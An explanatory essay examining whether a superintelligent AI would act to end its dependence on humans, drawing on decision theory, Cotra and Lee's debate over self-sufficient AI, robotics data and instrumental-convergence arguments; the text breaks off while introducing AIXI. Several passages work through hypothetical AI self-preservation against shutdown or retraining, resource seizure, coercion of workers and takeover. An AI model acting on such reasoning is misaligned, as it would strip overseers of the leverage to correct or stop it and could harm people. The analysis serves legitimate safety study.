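# Would a superintelligent AI plan its way out of depending on humans? Intelligence, rationality and foresight

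## The question and the ideas it rests on

Today's AI systems run on equipment that people build, power and repair. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it, disagree about whether a superintelligence would act to end this dependence. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. It depends on people if it needs their work, knowledge or permission to keep running or reach its goals. The question draws on decision theory and economics as much as on computer science, because the answer depends on what a system with goals would find worth doing over a long time.

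Suppose a superintelligent AI runs in a handful of data centres. Technicians replace its worn-out chips, a utility sells it electricity, and the managers of a company decide each year whether to go on paying for both. The company has launched a probe towards a neighbouring star and given the AI the single goal of receiving the probe's pictures and working out from them what the planets there are like. The pictures will arrive in fifty years, and nothing the AI does can make them arrive sooner. If the company goes bankrupt in year twelve, or a new manager shuts the AI down or gives it other work in year thirty, nobody will be there to receive them. The goal itself involves neither helping nor harming people.

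Whether a superintelligent AI would see that it depends on people and act to end that dependence is a separate question from whether high intelligence by itself makes this likely. An AI might try to free itself because its training happened to leave it with a strong aversion to shutdown, in which case its intelligence provided the means but not the motive. Or a highly intelligent AI might understand exactly how it depends on people for electricity and do nothing about it, because it gives almost no weight to an event fifty years away.

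A dependence-removing strategy is a course of action an AI takes because it will make the AI need humans less. For example, the AI might build robots to do the technicians' work or buy a power station. An action counts only if the AI takes it for that reason. If the company orders the AI to automate the data centres to save on wages, and the AI complies, it ends up needing fewer people but has not pursued a dependence-removing strategy.

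### Goals, expected utility and discounting

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions based on what it expects them to bring about. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. For the AI with the probe, analysing the pictures is the final goal. A working receiver and electricity in year fifty are instrumental goals, and the AI would drop either one if it stopped being useful. Independence from people would normally be an instrumental goal too. Somebody could build an AI that wanted independence for its own sake, but we would learn little about intelligence from its behaviour.

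To compare actions whose results are uncertain, decision theorists use expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by the probability that the action leads to it, added up over all the outcomes:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysing the pictures has a utility of 100 for the AI and failing to do so has a utility of 0. If the AI keeps relying on people, it estimates a 60% chance of success, for an expected utility of 60. If it builds its own repair robots, it estimates a 70% chance, for an expected utility of 70. The robots are then worth building as long as the effort and resources they take lower utility by less than 10.

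That calculation ignores the wait. Many models of choice include a discount factor, written γ, which is the number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies the value of an outcome for each period it must wait. With a period of one year, an outcome worth V in t years counts as γ^t × V now. At γ = 1 the wait makes no difference. Slightly lower values look much alike over a year and very different over fifty:

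| Years until the outcome | Share of its value that counts now, γ = 0.99 | Share of its value that counts now, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.005 |

Now suppose that building the robots means giving up 4 units of value immediately. Their benefit of 10 units arrives in year fifty, so it counts as about 6 for an AI with γ = 0.99 and about 0.05 for an AI with γ = 0.9. Only the patient AI builds the robots, even though the two agree about every fact, have the same goal and may be equally intelligent.

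In the probe example, an impatient agent has little reason to prevent a shutdown because everything it values arrives at the end. If its goal instead produced some value every year, as running a weather service might, a shutdown next spring would soon deprive it of some of that value, so it would have a reason to prevent one even at γ = 0.9. Patience therefore matters most when the goal is distant. The calculation also assumes that the agent works out expected utilities and acts on them, and whether highly intelligent systems choose that way is disputed.

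### The claim that machines will need people

The idea that machines' dependence on people might protect people predates the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. In his account, machines had developed from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern, and their usefulness to people played the part that natural selection plays among animals and plants. He expected machines to succeed humanity, and people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

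Butler presented this as a tolerable fate because owners look after animals they need. The machines "will treat us kindly, for their existence is as dependent upon ours" as human existence is upon the lower animals. People would feed the machines, deliver their young, cure them when they were sick, and bury their dead or work the corpses into new machines. He thought that if every animal in Great Britain except man died and foreign trade stopped at the same moment, a terrible number of people would die, and that machines without people would be as badly off or worse.

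The letter is less consistent about how long this would last. Butler first says that humans will always handle the reproduction of machines. A few lines later, he grants that machines may develop reproductive organs in the distant future, since people want them to and machinery already helps to make machinery. The promise of kindness gave him little comfort, and his letter ends with a call to destroy every machine.

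In a letter to Charles Darwin on 11 May 1872 about *Erewhon*, the novel in which he reworked the idea, Butler called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun", so he should not be read as a forecaster. The reasoning can be assessed whether or not he meant it, and his concession about reproduction has held up best. Its modern counterpart is the question of when there could be a self-sufficient AI, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra defines as AI systems with enough machinery to maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, the other speaker thought that humanoid robots were nowhere near good enough to replace people. Once a fully capable prototype existed, he expected another 10 to 20 years before there were 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired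 robots. On those figures, if a prototype appeared at any time in the next thirty years, the robots could arrive before the probe's pictures. The AI waiting for the pictures therefore could not assume that it would need technicians for the whole fifty years.

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, gave two further reasons why machines might want people around, neither of which depends on people doing the repairs. According to an author who interviewed him for a book on the singularity, he said that it is very hard to get rid of all dependencies, and that people would serve the machines as a backup. Yet his earlier essay *Technological Singularity* says that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would not be humankind's tool. The essay quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued that such a machine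 would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion".

Vinge compared life to a kind of program that consists largely of calls to other pieces of code, where deleting a piece that looks idle can break something elsewhere in the program. An AI that replaced its technicians and its power company might find out too late that it had also relied on the one firm that made a particular lubricant. This risk is a good reason for an AI to go slowly and check, but a weaker reason for it never to finish replacing the humans it depends on, since a superintelligence could presumably look for such links and test substitutes while people were still there to help.

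According to the backup argument, machines have a reason to keep people as insurance. If some disaster wiped out every machine, people would in time build up to a singularity again, because it is in their nature. Unlike Butler's argument, this one would still apply to an AI that no longer needed any human labour. But it works only for an AI that cares whether machines of some kind exist in the future. The AI with the probe gains nothing if people build a different AI two centuries after the signal has passed.

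In 2012 Kaj Sotala, who was helping to write a survey of proposed responses to the dangers of advanced AI, publicly asked for more arguments of this sort. His category for them, "They Will Need Us", covered the claim that AI poses no great risk because it will always need something that humans have, and will therefore preserve them. Besides Butler, he had little to put in it except the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who had argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that people can see the truth of certain mathematical statements that a given machine cannot prove. Lucas was arguing against the idea that minds are machines, and his argument is widely rejected. Even if it were sound, it would give an AI a reason to keep people only if the AI cared about such statements. Sotala wanted arguments that humans have something an AI could not replace, and he wanted to keep these separate from the economic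 claim that AIs would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) is a survey published in a physics journal. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. The survey names Butler as possibly the earliest advocate of giving the technology up. Its review of reasons for doing nothing has no heading called "They Will Need Us", but two passages in the survey bear on that category, one of them about hardware. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that an AI that needs people to produce better hardware can improve only as fast as that need allows, but they add that manufacturers may have automated much of the work by the time such an AI exists. The case for lasting need depends heavily on whether this conjecture about the order of events is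 right.

The other passage concerns trade. According to the principle of comparative advantage, a party that is better at everything still gains by leaving to others the work in which its own lead is smallest. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that this assumes the AIs lack either the will or the opportunity to eliminate people and replace them with better trading partners. They borrow an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. The number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine took over much of their work. Clark observed that there was always some wage at which those horses could have stayed employed, but it was too low to cover their feed. Butler had used the horse as his example of a creature that is safe because its master needs it.

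### Being needed and being treated well

Needing people would not guarantee that machines treat them kindly, though Butler infers one from the other. Slave owners needed the people they enslaved. An AI that depended on technicians might keep them at work by threats, or by making sure they had nowhere else to go. It could also need some people and have no use for the rest. Running some data centres and power stations takes a small fraction of the world's population, and a backup of the kind Vinge described could be smaller still.

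AIs might also treat humans well without needing them. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson for a legal order that both humans and AIs would find it in their interest to uphold. Younger people could band together and seize the wealth of retired people, who no longer contribute to production, but they do not. AIs might similarly let humanity "retire" on its savings. The horses had no such protection because they had no property or legal standing. However, Sotala and Yampolskiy add that AIs might have no reason to keep people around once people had negligible power.

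Ending its dependence would therefore not in itself mean that the AI had harmed anyone. The technicians might find other jobs. But people would lose a form of leverage. As long as the AI needs them, they can refuse to work or switch off the power, and the AI has to take that into account. Afterwards, their safety would depend on the AI's goals and on whatever laws or force still constrained it.

In Butler's letter, people end the machines' dependence because they want machines that reproduce. The present debate is about whether an AI would end its dependence on its own initiative. On one view, a sufficiently capable AI with lasting goals would recognise its dependence on people as a threat to those goals and work to end it, almost whatever the goals were. This is an application of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar instrumental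 goals, such as survival and resources. On the opposing view, intelligence does not guarantee rational choice or consistent long-range planning, so an AI could outperform people at nearly every cognitive task and still never form such a plan, or form one and fail to keep to it.

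## What AI systems depend on people for

An AI can depend on people for physical supplies, knowledge and permission. It may need people to provide electricity, repairs and new chips, and to do the mining and manufacturing behind them. It may also need skills that engineers have never written down, which it cannot learn by reading. An AI depends on people for permission if they can switch it off, retrain it or replace it with another system.

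An AI could stop depending on people in some of these ways but not others. Suppose the company that launched the probe has robots do all its repairs and gives the AI complete records of how every machine works. The AI no longer needs technicians for their labor or expertise, but in year thirty a new manager can still retrain it to run a weather service.

Conversely, an AI could depend on people's labor while needing nobody's permission and little human knowledge. Cotra's opponent in the Asterisk conversation, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, imagined a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces that tell them exactly what to do. Such an AI would stop if the people stopped working. Lee hoped that people would not put up with this, but he thought it could become technically possible a decade or more before robots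 can do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

An AI needs people's permission partly because it needs the supplies they control, such as electricity. If it ignores a manager's instructions, the utility can enforce the manager's decision by cutting the power. An AI with its own power station would be harder to switch off, but people could still cut its network connection or send soldiers.

Physical supply involves the most people and places. GLOBAÏA's map of the AI supply chain covers 394 factories, mines, offices and other sites. One is Spruce Pine in North Carolina, which dominates the supply of a kind of quartz the industry needs. Another is Veldhoven, the Dutch town where workers build every extreme-ultraviolet scanner, the machine that prints the finest patterns on chips. An AI stops almost at once without electricity, but it can run without Veldhoven until its chips and spares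 wear out. The AI with the probe might run for much of its fifty years on a private power station and a warehouse of spare chips, provided that something could install them.

### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 5 January 2026) proposes a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone to replace "AGI", a term Cotra finds too vague for forecasting. The machinery such a population needs includes its chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. This milestone is much stricter than keeping one AI running for fifty years.

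The AIs must also be able to go on copying themselves indefinitely after every human has died. At first, Cotra says, they might multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings and power sources for them. They would need substitutes for materials that ran short. They might also have to cope with pollution from their own industry and protect themselves against geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. She expects this to require science well beyond what people know today.

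Her test covers supply and knowledge but not permission, because it imagines that everyone who could withhold permission is dead. An AI population could pass the test while living people still had full power to shut it down. It could also fail the test and still be in charge. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while depending on people for key physical tasks.

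Capability alone does not satisfy the definition. AIs might be able to run every power station through robots while people still do the work because nobody has installed the robots. If those people died, the AIs might fail to build robots fast enough to keep the grid running, though Cotra allows that they might find a creative way out. She considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of the definition. She expects companies to automate the whole chain quickly for profit once AIs can run it, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a gap of decades disagrees with her about the future, and the definition makes that disagreement explicit.

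Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. On this view, if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AI population could probably survive and keep growing for centuries.

### Lee's objections and the state of robots

Lee gives the same event less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is about fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. The disagreement is mostly about the physical world, since he would not be surprised if AIs had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years.

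His case rests partly on experience with earlier robots. Six years before the conversation, he went to see Starship's wheeled delivery robots, which carried lunch around a university at four miles an hour. They worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He could not say exactly why, though he suspected repairs, human upkeep and thin profits more than a missing invention. He drew a similar lesson from self-driving cars. Ten years ago, the software of Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, handled 99% of cases correctly, but it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

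Lee doubts that robots have good enough hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift an object without crushing it. Cotra suspects that robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do. Evidence from late 2026 partly supports both views. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity but are less sensitive than human hands, which can easily find a single grain of sand by touch.

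The robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of trials of household tasks, such as making beds and folding towels, in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. If the robots were otherwise the same, better training of their AI produced the whole improvement, as Cotra would expect. But this is the company's own result, and its robots still failed in 44% of the trials.

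Lee worries about repair costs at least as much as about hands. He says a prototype robot costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. But prices have fallen quickly. Hindustan Times reports that a humanoid comparable to one that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs around $50,000.

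Durability is harder to judge because the trials have been short and the work simple. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a Figure robot worked for eleven months and more than 1,250 hours, loading 90,000 metal parts. But according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, it did only this job, and humanoids slow down or stop when a part or its position changes. At a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, about a dozen humanoids had a success rate above 98% over a year. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* adds that they took 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15. It also reports that the industry does not expect humanoids to take over work such as welding or wiring in car plants for at least eight years.

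Building enough robots would also take time. Cotra argued that if robots had adequate bodies and production doubled every year, forecasters should extrapolate the trend, as they do for solar panels. Lee agreed that manufacturing follows fairly predictable learning curves once it takes off, but did not agree that this would solve the repair problem. The most detailed estimate of how fast production could grow comes from the research institute Epoch AI. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) put output in 2025 at about 16,000 humanoids, doubling every six months. They warn against relying on that trend, because the starting numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

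Denain and Rivière also considered a case where robots suddenly become useful for most manual work and demand jumps at the end of 2027. New factories take at best 6 to 9 months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. Humanoids also need precision reducers, gears that trade a motor's speed for turning force, and the current supply would limit production to about 500,000 robots a year. Hands with many joints would need more reducers, so the dexterity Lee asks for would make mass production harder. Given these limits, they think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

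Whether that is fast depends on how many robots an AI population needs. Cotra spoke of millions of bodies, which factories making 5 to 10 million a year could supply almost immediately. Lee spoke of 100 million or a billion. Making 100 million would take ten years at a steady 10 million a year, but if output kept doubling annually, the factories would pass that number in the fourth year. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots, which would speed it up later.

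Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would count against his view. That rise has arguably begun. TechNode (2026) reports that about 19,100 shipped in the first half of 2026, up from roughly 5,100 a year earlier. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*.

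The counts differ more seriously on what the robots are used for. TechNode's report puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, whereas Counterpoint Research finds that entertainment, data collection and research made up more than 60%, and service and guidance another 19%, which leaves at most about a fifth for everything else, including factory work. The categories may overlap, since a robot hired out to dance in a shopping centre is arguably in commercial use. Until more of the robots do jobs that people would otherwise do, the growth in shipments is weak evidence for Cotra's date.

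### Tacit knowledge in chip plants

An AI with a perfect robot body would still need to know what to do with it, and some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have learned it by practice and have not put it into words. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, or fabs. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

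The same worry comes up in older arguments about how large a population must be to keep its technology. In *The Tasmania Effect*, Farrell (2010) discusses Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's idea that small isolated populations can lose complex skills, but cautions that it seems to rest more on modelling than on direct evidence. The novelist Charles Stross, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, argues that even a niche needing only 500 specialists requires somebody to train about 20 new ones every year. AIs would avoid this repeated training, since people can copy a trained model, but they would still have to acquire the skill once.

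Cotra describes two ways AIs might learn these tacit skills. Companies could train AIs on them directly, because automating a fab worker's job is profitable. Or AIs might become good enough at learning to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she expects AIs to take over AI research before they take over the production of chips and power. She thinks the resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. The second route therefore depends on a forecast about AI research, but evidence about the first is already coming from fabs.

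Some of the work that people still do in fabs takes little special knowledge, such as unpacking products, moving materials between floors and, in older plants, pushing containers of wafers on carts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*. Maintenance is closer to what Lee has in mind. Samsung set up a permanent team for fab robots on 1 September 2026, and maintenance is its likely first target. Wang's (2026) *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* says this work "still depends heavily on engineers". Automating it will take time because the procedures differ between pieces of equipment and Samsung has to standardise them before robots can follow them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*.

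Companies are nonetheless turning this kind of skill into data. Samsung has built a platform for sharing process data with its suppliers in real time, to prepare for a fab without workers. The headline of TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026) presents the plan as a way to free the company from the threat of union strikes. Outside the chip industry, a San Francisco startup called Asimov pays people to wear sensors while they work, according to Hindustan Times.

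Samsung and SK hynix, another large maker of memory chips, each plan to have an autonomous chip factory by 2030. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, will start testing Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas on site in early 2027. Its current robots do inspections, and people still fix the faults the robots find. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026) reports that two four-legged robots in Singapore have made more than 90,000 inspections since April and succeeded on 99% of their missions.

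Cotra is right that companies are trying to capture tacit knowledge, but Lee is also right that they have barely started to do so in maintenance. Samsung would still own an autonomous fab. Its workers could no longer stop production by striking, but its managers could still decide which AI ran the plant.

### Routes that avoid robots

A superintelligence might not need familiar kinds of robots. Cotra can imagine AIs in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. These machines would replace much of the long industrial chain and much of the tacit knowledge it requires. A commenter on the essay *The industrial explosion* proposes larger robots grown from living tissue. Fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days without a global supply chain, so the commenter suggests growing large numbers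 of small organisms and merging them into big working bodies.

Nobody has built anything like this, and Lee thinks it could take decades. He points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Human hands, whose cuts heal, may be similarly hard to reproduce in steel and plastic. He accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way to do it eventually.

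The disagreement is about how quickly systems far more intelligent than any human could discover radically new technology, and data on robot shipments cannot settle it. Cotra thinks a very low probability for this route is hard to justify. Her early date is therefore less sensitive to setbacks in humanoid robotics, but this part of her forecast has the least evidence behind it.

### How many people an AI population needs

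AI systems are self-sufficient when they need no people, but Cotra considers weaker milestones more relevant to policy. They include how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AIs and how much expertise those people need. Lee's society of earpieces, for example, might still employ a huge workforce, but the AI could replace almost any worker with an untrained stranger.

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Neither offers a calculation, and Cotra would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time. Estimates for human civilisation are higher. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes Stross's estimate that the minimum for maintaining the technology of 2010 is between 100 million and a billion people. His estimate covers things that AIs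 could do without, such as civil aviation. But chip workers need food, doctors and schools for their children, so a count of only the people who work directly on AI's supply chain would be too low.

The total number of people AI systems depend on may rise before it falls. The industry association SEMI projects that chipmakers will need a million more skilled workers by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis*. But more chips can support more AIs, so the number of people needed per AI could shrink even as the industry hires.

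People would have less leverage over an AI if it needed only thousands of workers instead of tens of millions. An AI could not easily bribe or threaten tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries, and even a small share of them could halt something essential by refusing to work. Cotra worries that if the AI needed only a few thousand, a small number of people whom it coerced, or who willingly took its side, could be enough to keep it running after a takeover, even if the rest of humanity refused to cooperate.

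Lee doubts that the number of people needed will fall so low while robots remain imperfect. Robots might do 99% of a job and leave 1% to a person, but the jobs are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile produces something essential, somebody has to be at that mine. People also climb telephone poles and drag cables through crawl spaces. He thinks the work left over would require far more than thousands of people, possibly tens or hundreds of millions.

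He also argues that if an AI needed only a thousand human bodies, it could use a thousand poor-quality robots instead and keep repairing them, even if they broke down every week. If so, the stage at which a few thousand people are indispensable might be short, because the AI could soon replace them too. This argument holds for ordinary physical work, but such robots would not help an AI if the last thousand people it needed were the only ones who knew how to keep the scanners from Veldhoven running.

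In a later post, Cotra measures the same progress by output. She observes that in every major sector, from farming to finance, production would still stop completely if all the people left, however many machines remained. A sector reaches what she calls adequacy when machines alone can produce anything at all. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as is already the case in chess. Bare self-sufficiency corresponds roughly to adequacy in the production of AI, so an AI population could survive without people and still lose most of its output if they disappeared.

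It may be hard to tell when AIs have reached that point. Cotra expects a period in which robots and AIs do most of the work, people do a few scattered jobs, and nobody is sure whether those people can be replaced.

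## The argument that a capable agent would reduce its dependence

Robots that could do the technicians' work would give an AI a way to stop needing technicians, but not a reason to. The argument that a capable AI would have a reason, and would act on it, rests on five premises:

1. The AI has a goal that extends over time, so that events years from now affect how well it does.
2. It represents itself as a physical system that people keep running and could stop or alter.
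3. Depending on people lowers its chance of achieving the goal, compared with depending on them less.
4. There is a way of depending on them less that it can afford, meaning that the way costs less than it gains, measured by the goal.
5. The AI searches widely enough to find that way, and acts on what it finds.

If all five premises are true of an AI, it will adopt a strategy that removes its dependence on humans. Hardly anyone would dispute that step, but people disagree about which AIs the premises are true of. Applying them to almost any capable AI, whatever its goal, is a much stronger claim than applying them to the AI with the probe, whose goal is stipulated in the example.

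### Why the AI needs no wish to survive

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in advanced AI systems of any design unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. He chose a chess robot to show that the argument does not assume machines share the human desire to stay alive for its own sake.

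He spells out the reasoning in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot's utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games if somebody unplugs it, so preventing this becomes an instrumental goal. If it believes the roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to stop him permanently, and nothing in the utility function counts against murder. It also has reasons to back up its data, guard against intruders and spread copies of itself across different places, so that losing any one copy matters less. It even has a reason to rob banks, because more computing power and money for chess tutors would help it win.

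Omohundro wrote about self-protection and resources, which overlap only partly with independence. A robot with copies in forty countries would no longer need one roboticist's permission, but it would still need people to run the power grids there.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its standard form. He argues that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, without having a drive to file.

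Bostrom thinks that, for an AI, keeping its final goals is in a sense more fundamental than surviving, because software can move to another machine or copy itself exactly. For the AI with the probe, a copy that still had the goal of analysing the pictures would be as good as the original, but the original would be useless for that goal if it were retrained to run a weather service.

A short calculation makes the role of survival exact. Let q be the probability that the AI, or a copy with the same goal, is running when the pictures arrive. Let a be the chance that the pictures get analysed if it is running, and b the chance if it is not. If success has utility U, then:

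EU = U × [q × a + (1 − q) × b]

Raising q by Δq therefore adds U × Δq × (a − b). The AI doesn't value running for its own sake, so q matters only because a and b differ. In the earlier example, U was 100, a was 1 and b was 0, so raising q from 0.6 to 0.7 was worth 10, more than the 4 given up for the robots.

Now suppose the company would otherwise give the signal to a different AI, which has an 80% chance of succeeding. The same robots are then worth only 2, and the AI does better not to build them. If the other AI were more reliable, a − b would be negative, and the first AI would have a reason to let it take over. An AI that wanted to survive for its own sake would resist in all of these cases.

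### A formal model of taking resources

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, constructed a mathematical model in which they could prove part of the claim. They divide a universe into n regions, each of which is in some state. At every step an agent chooses an action in each region. The actions open to it there depend on the resources it assigns to the region, and an action can use up resources or yield new ones. Energy and matter count as resources, and so does technology, because a machine can make new actions possible. The agent's utility is a sum over the final states of the regions:

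U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent always picks a feasible plan with the highest total utility. It is indifferent to a region if the region's final state doesn't affect the agent's utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan within one region a "cheap lunch" if it returns the resources it uses and yields some new ones, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

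Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that contains a cheap lunch, and some optimal plan leaves enough spare resources to start on it. The paper's first theorem is that at least one optimal plan then takes resources from that region. This means only that we can't rule out the agent taking them, since it might do equally well without them.

The second theorem gives a condition under which the agent is certain to take them. Let u be the best total it can reach in the other regions without drawing anything from this one. If the cheap lunch would supply the resources for a plan that scores more than u in those other regions, every optimal plan takes resources from this region. This is because a plan that takes nothing from the region scores at most u elsewhere, by definition, and the region itself adds the same constant to every plan's score. The plan that uses the cheap lunch therefore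 scores more overall.

An agent that cares about the region may still take its resources. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. According to the third theorem, if the resources make a total utility above u + Δ possible elsewhere, every optimal plan takes them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region of four 0s and is indifferent to a neighbouring region, also of four bits. If it leaves the neighbouring region alone, it must burn two of its own bits to change the other two, and it ends with two 1s. If it burns the neighbouring region's bits instead, it ends with four. It would leave that region alone only if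 it valued doing so at more than 2.

People in the neighbouring region are safe from this agent only if it cares enough about them or if taking their resources would use up more resources than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that plentiful resources elsewhere would not be enough to protect people. An agent with access to the asteroid belt could still gain by taking resources from Earth, where each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. It would trade with people only as long as it gained more from trading than from taking their resources.

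The theorems are easy to prove, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say, and much of what matters for dependence is in the assumptions. In their model the agent stands outside its universe, so nobody can switch it off. They suggest a crude repair, in which the agent loses the power to affect anything once certain regions enter certain states. If the managers' office were such a region, the agent would have a reason to control what happened there. But the modeller would have added the agent's dependence on the office by hand.

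The agent also knows the exact result of every action and always finds a best plan, so the model guarantees the fifth premise. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are confident that a powerful but imperfect system would be very likely to take the same resources if it could work out how, but they say the model is not suited to finding the conditions under which such a system would start to do so. Finally, only the end state counts, so a plan that takes a thousand years scores as highly as one that reaches the same state in a day. This is equivalent to a discount factor of 1, which makes the agent as far-sighted as possible.

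### Lasting goals and reliable people

Some goals give an agent no reason to want independence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Gathering resources or developing technology would only delay the delivery.

Bostrom has a partial answer for goals that look limited in this way. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could recount them, test them against the specification, then test the testing equipment. Each check would slightly raise the probability that it had succeeded, and it could keep acquiring resources for further checks indefinitely. But he says this applies only if checking has no relevant downside and the AI has no better use for its time. Since each check raises the probability by less than the one before, even a very small downside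 to each check would eventually outweigh the gain, and the AI would stop.

Gallow also wonders why a superintelligence would need desires at all. Plenty of technology performs tasks without wanting anything in more than a loose sense, and a machine might direct air traffic or calculate the digits of π in the same way. He sets this doubt aside for the sake of argument. The usual reply is that developers will have commercial reasons to build AIs with goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose argument other writers on AI risk often use, includes the premise that there will be strong incentives to build systems that plan and act in pursuit of objectives. A company with a fifty-year mission, for example, would want a system that keeps working towards it. Such incentives make it likely that some AIs will have lasting goals, but they don't show that intelligence itself produces those goals.

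Even an AI with a lasting goal might do well to rely on people. If there is a 1% chance each year that managers will close its project or give it other work, the project's chance of lasting fifty years is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If the annual risk is 0.1%, that chance is about 95%, so complete independence could add at most five percentage points. If the annual risk is 5%, the chance is about 8%. An AI therefore has more to gain from independence when its goal takes longer or the people it depends on are less reliable.

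The comparison must also include the risks of independence. Robots can fail, perhaps all at once if they share a design fault, and human technicians might notice a problem that nobody had anticipated. Bostrom makes a similar point about knowledge, that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own expertise. Similarly, an AI with dependable technicians may have little need for robots. The third premise can therefore be false even for an AI that understands its position perfectly.

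### Whether the AI would know that people run it

A superintelligence might not know what it runs on. AIXI, the best-known mathematical ideal of a general learner, does not. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a definition of a perfect reasoner, which no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. It discards those its observations contradict and chooses the action with the highest expected reward according to the rest.

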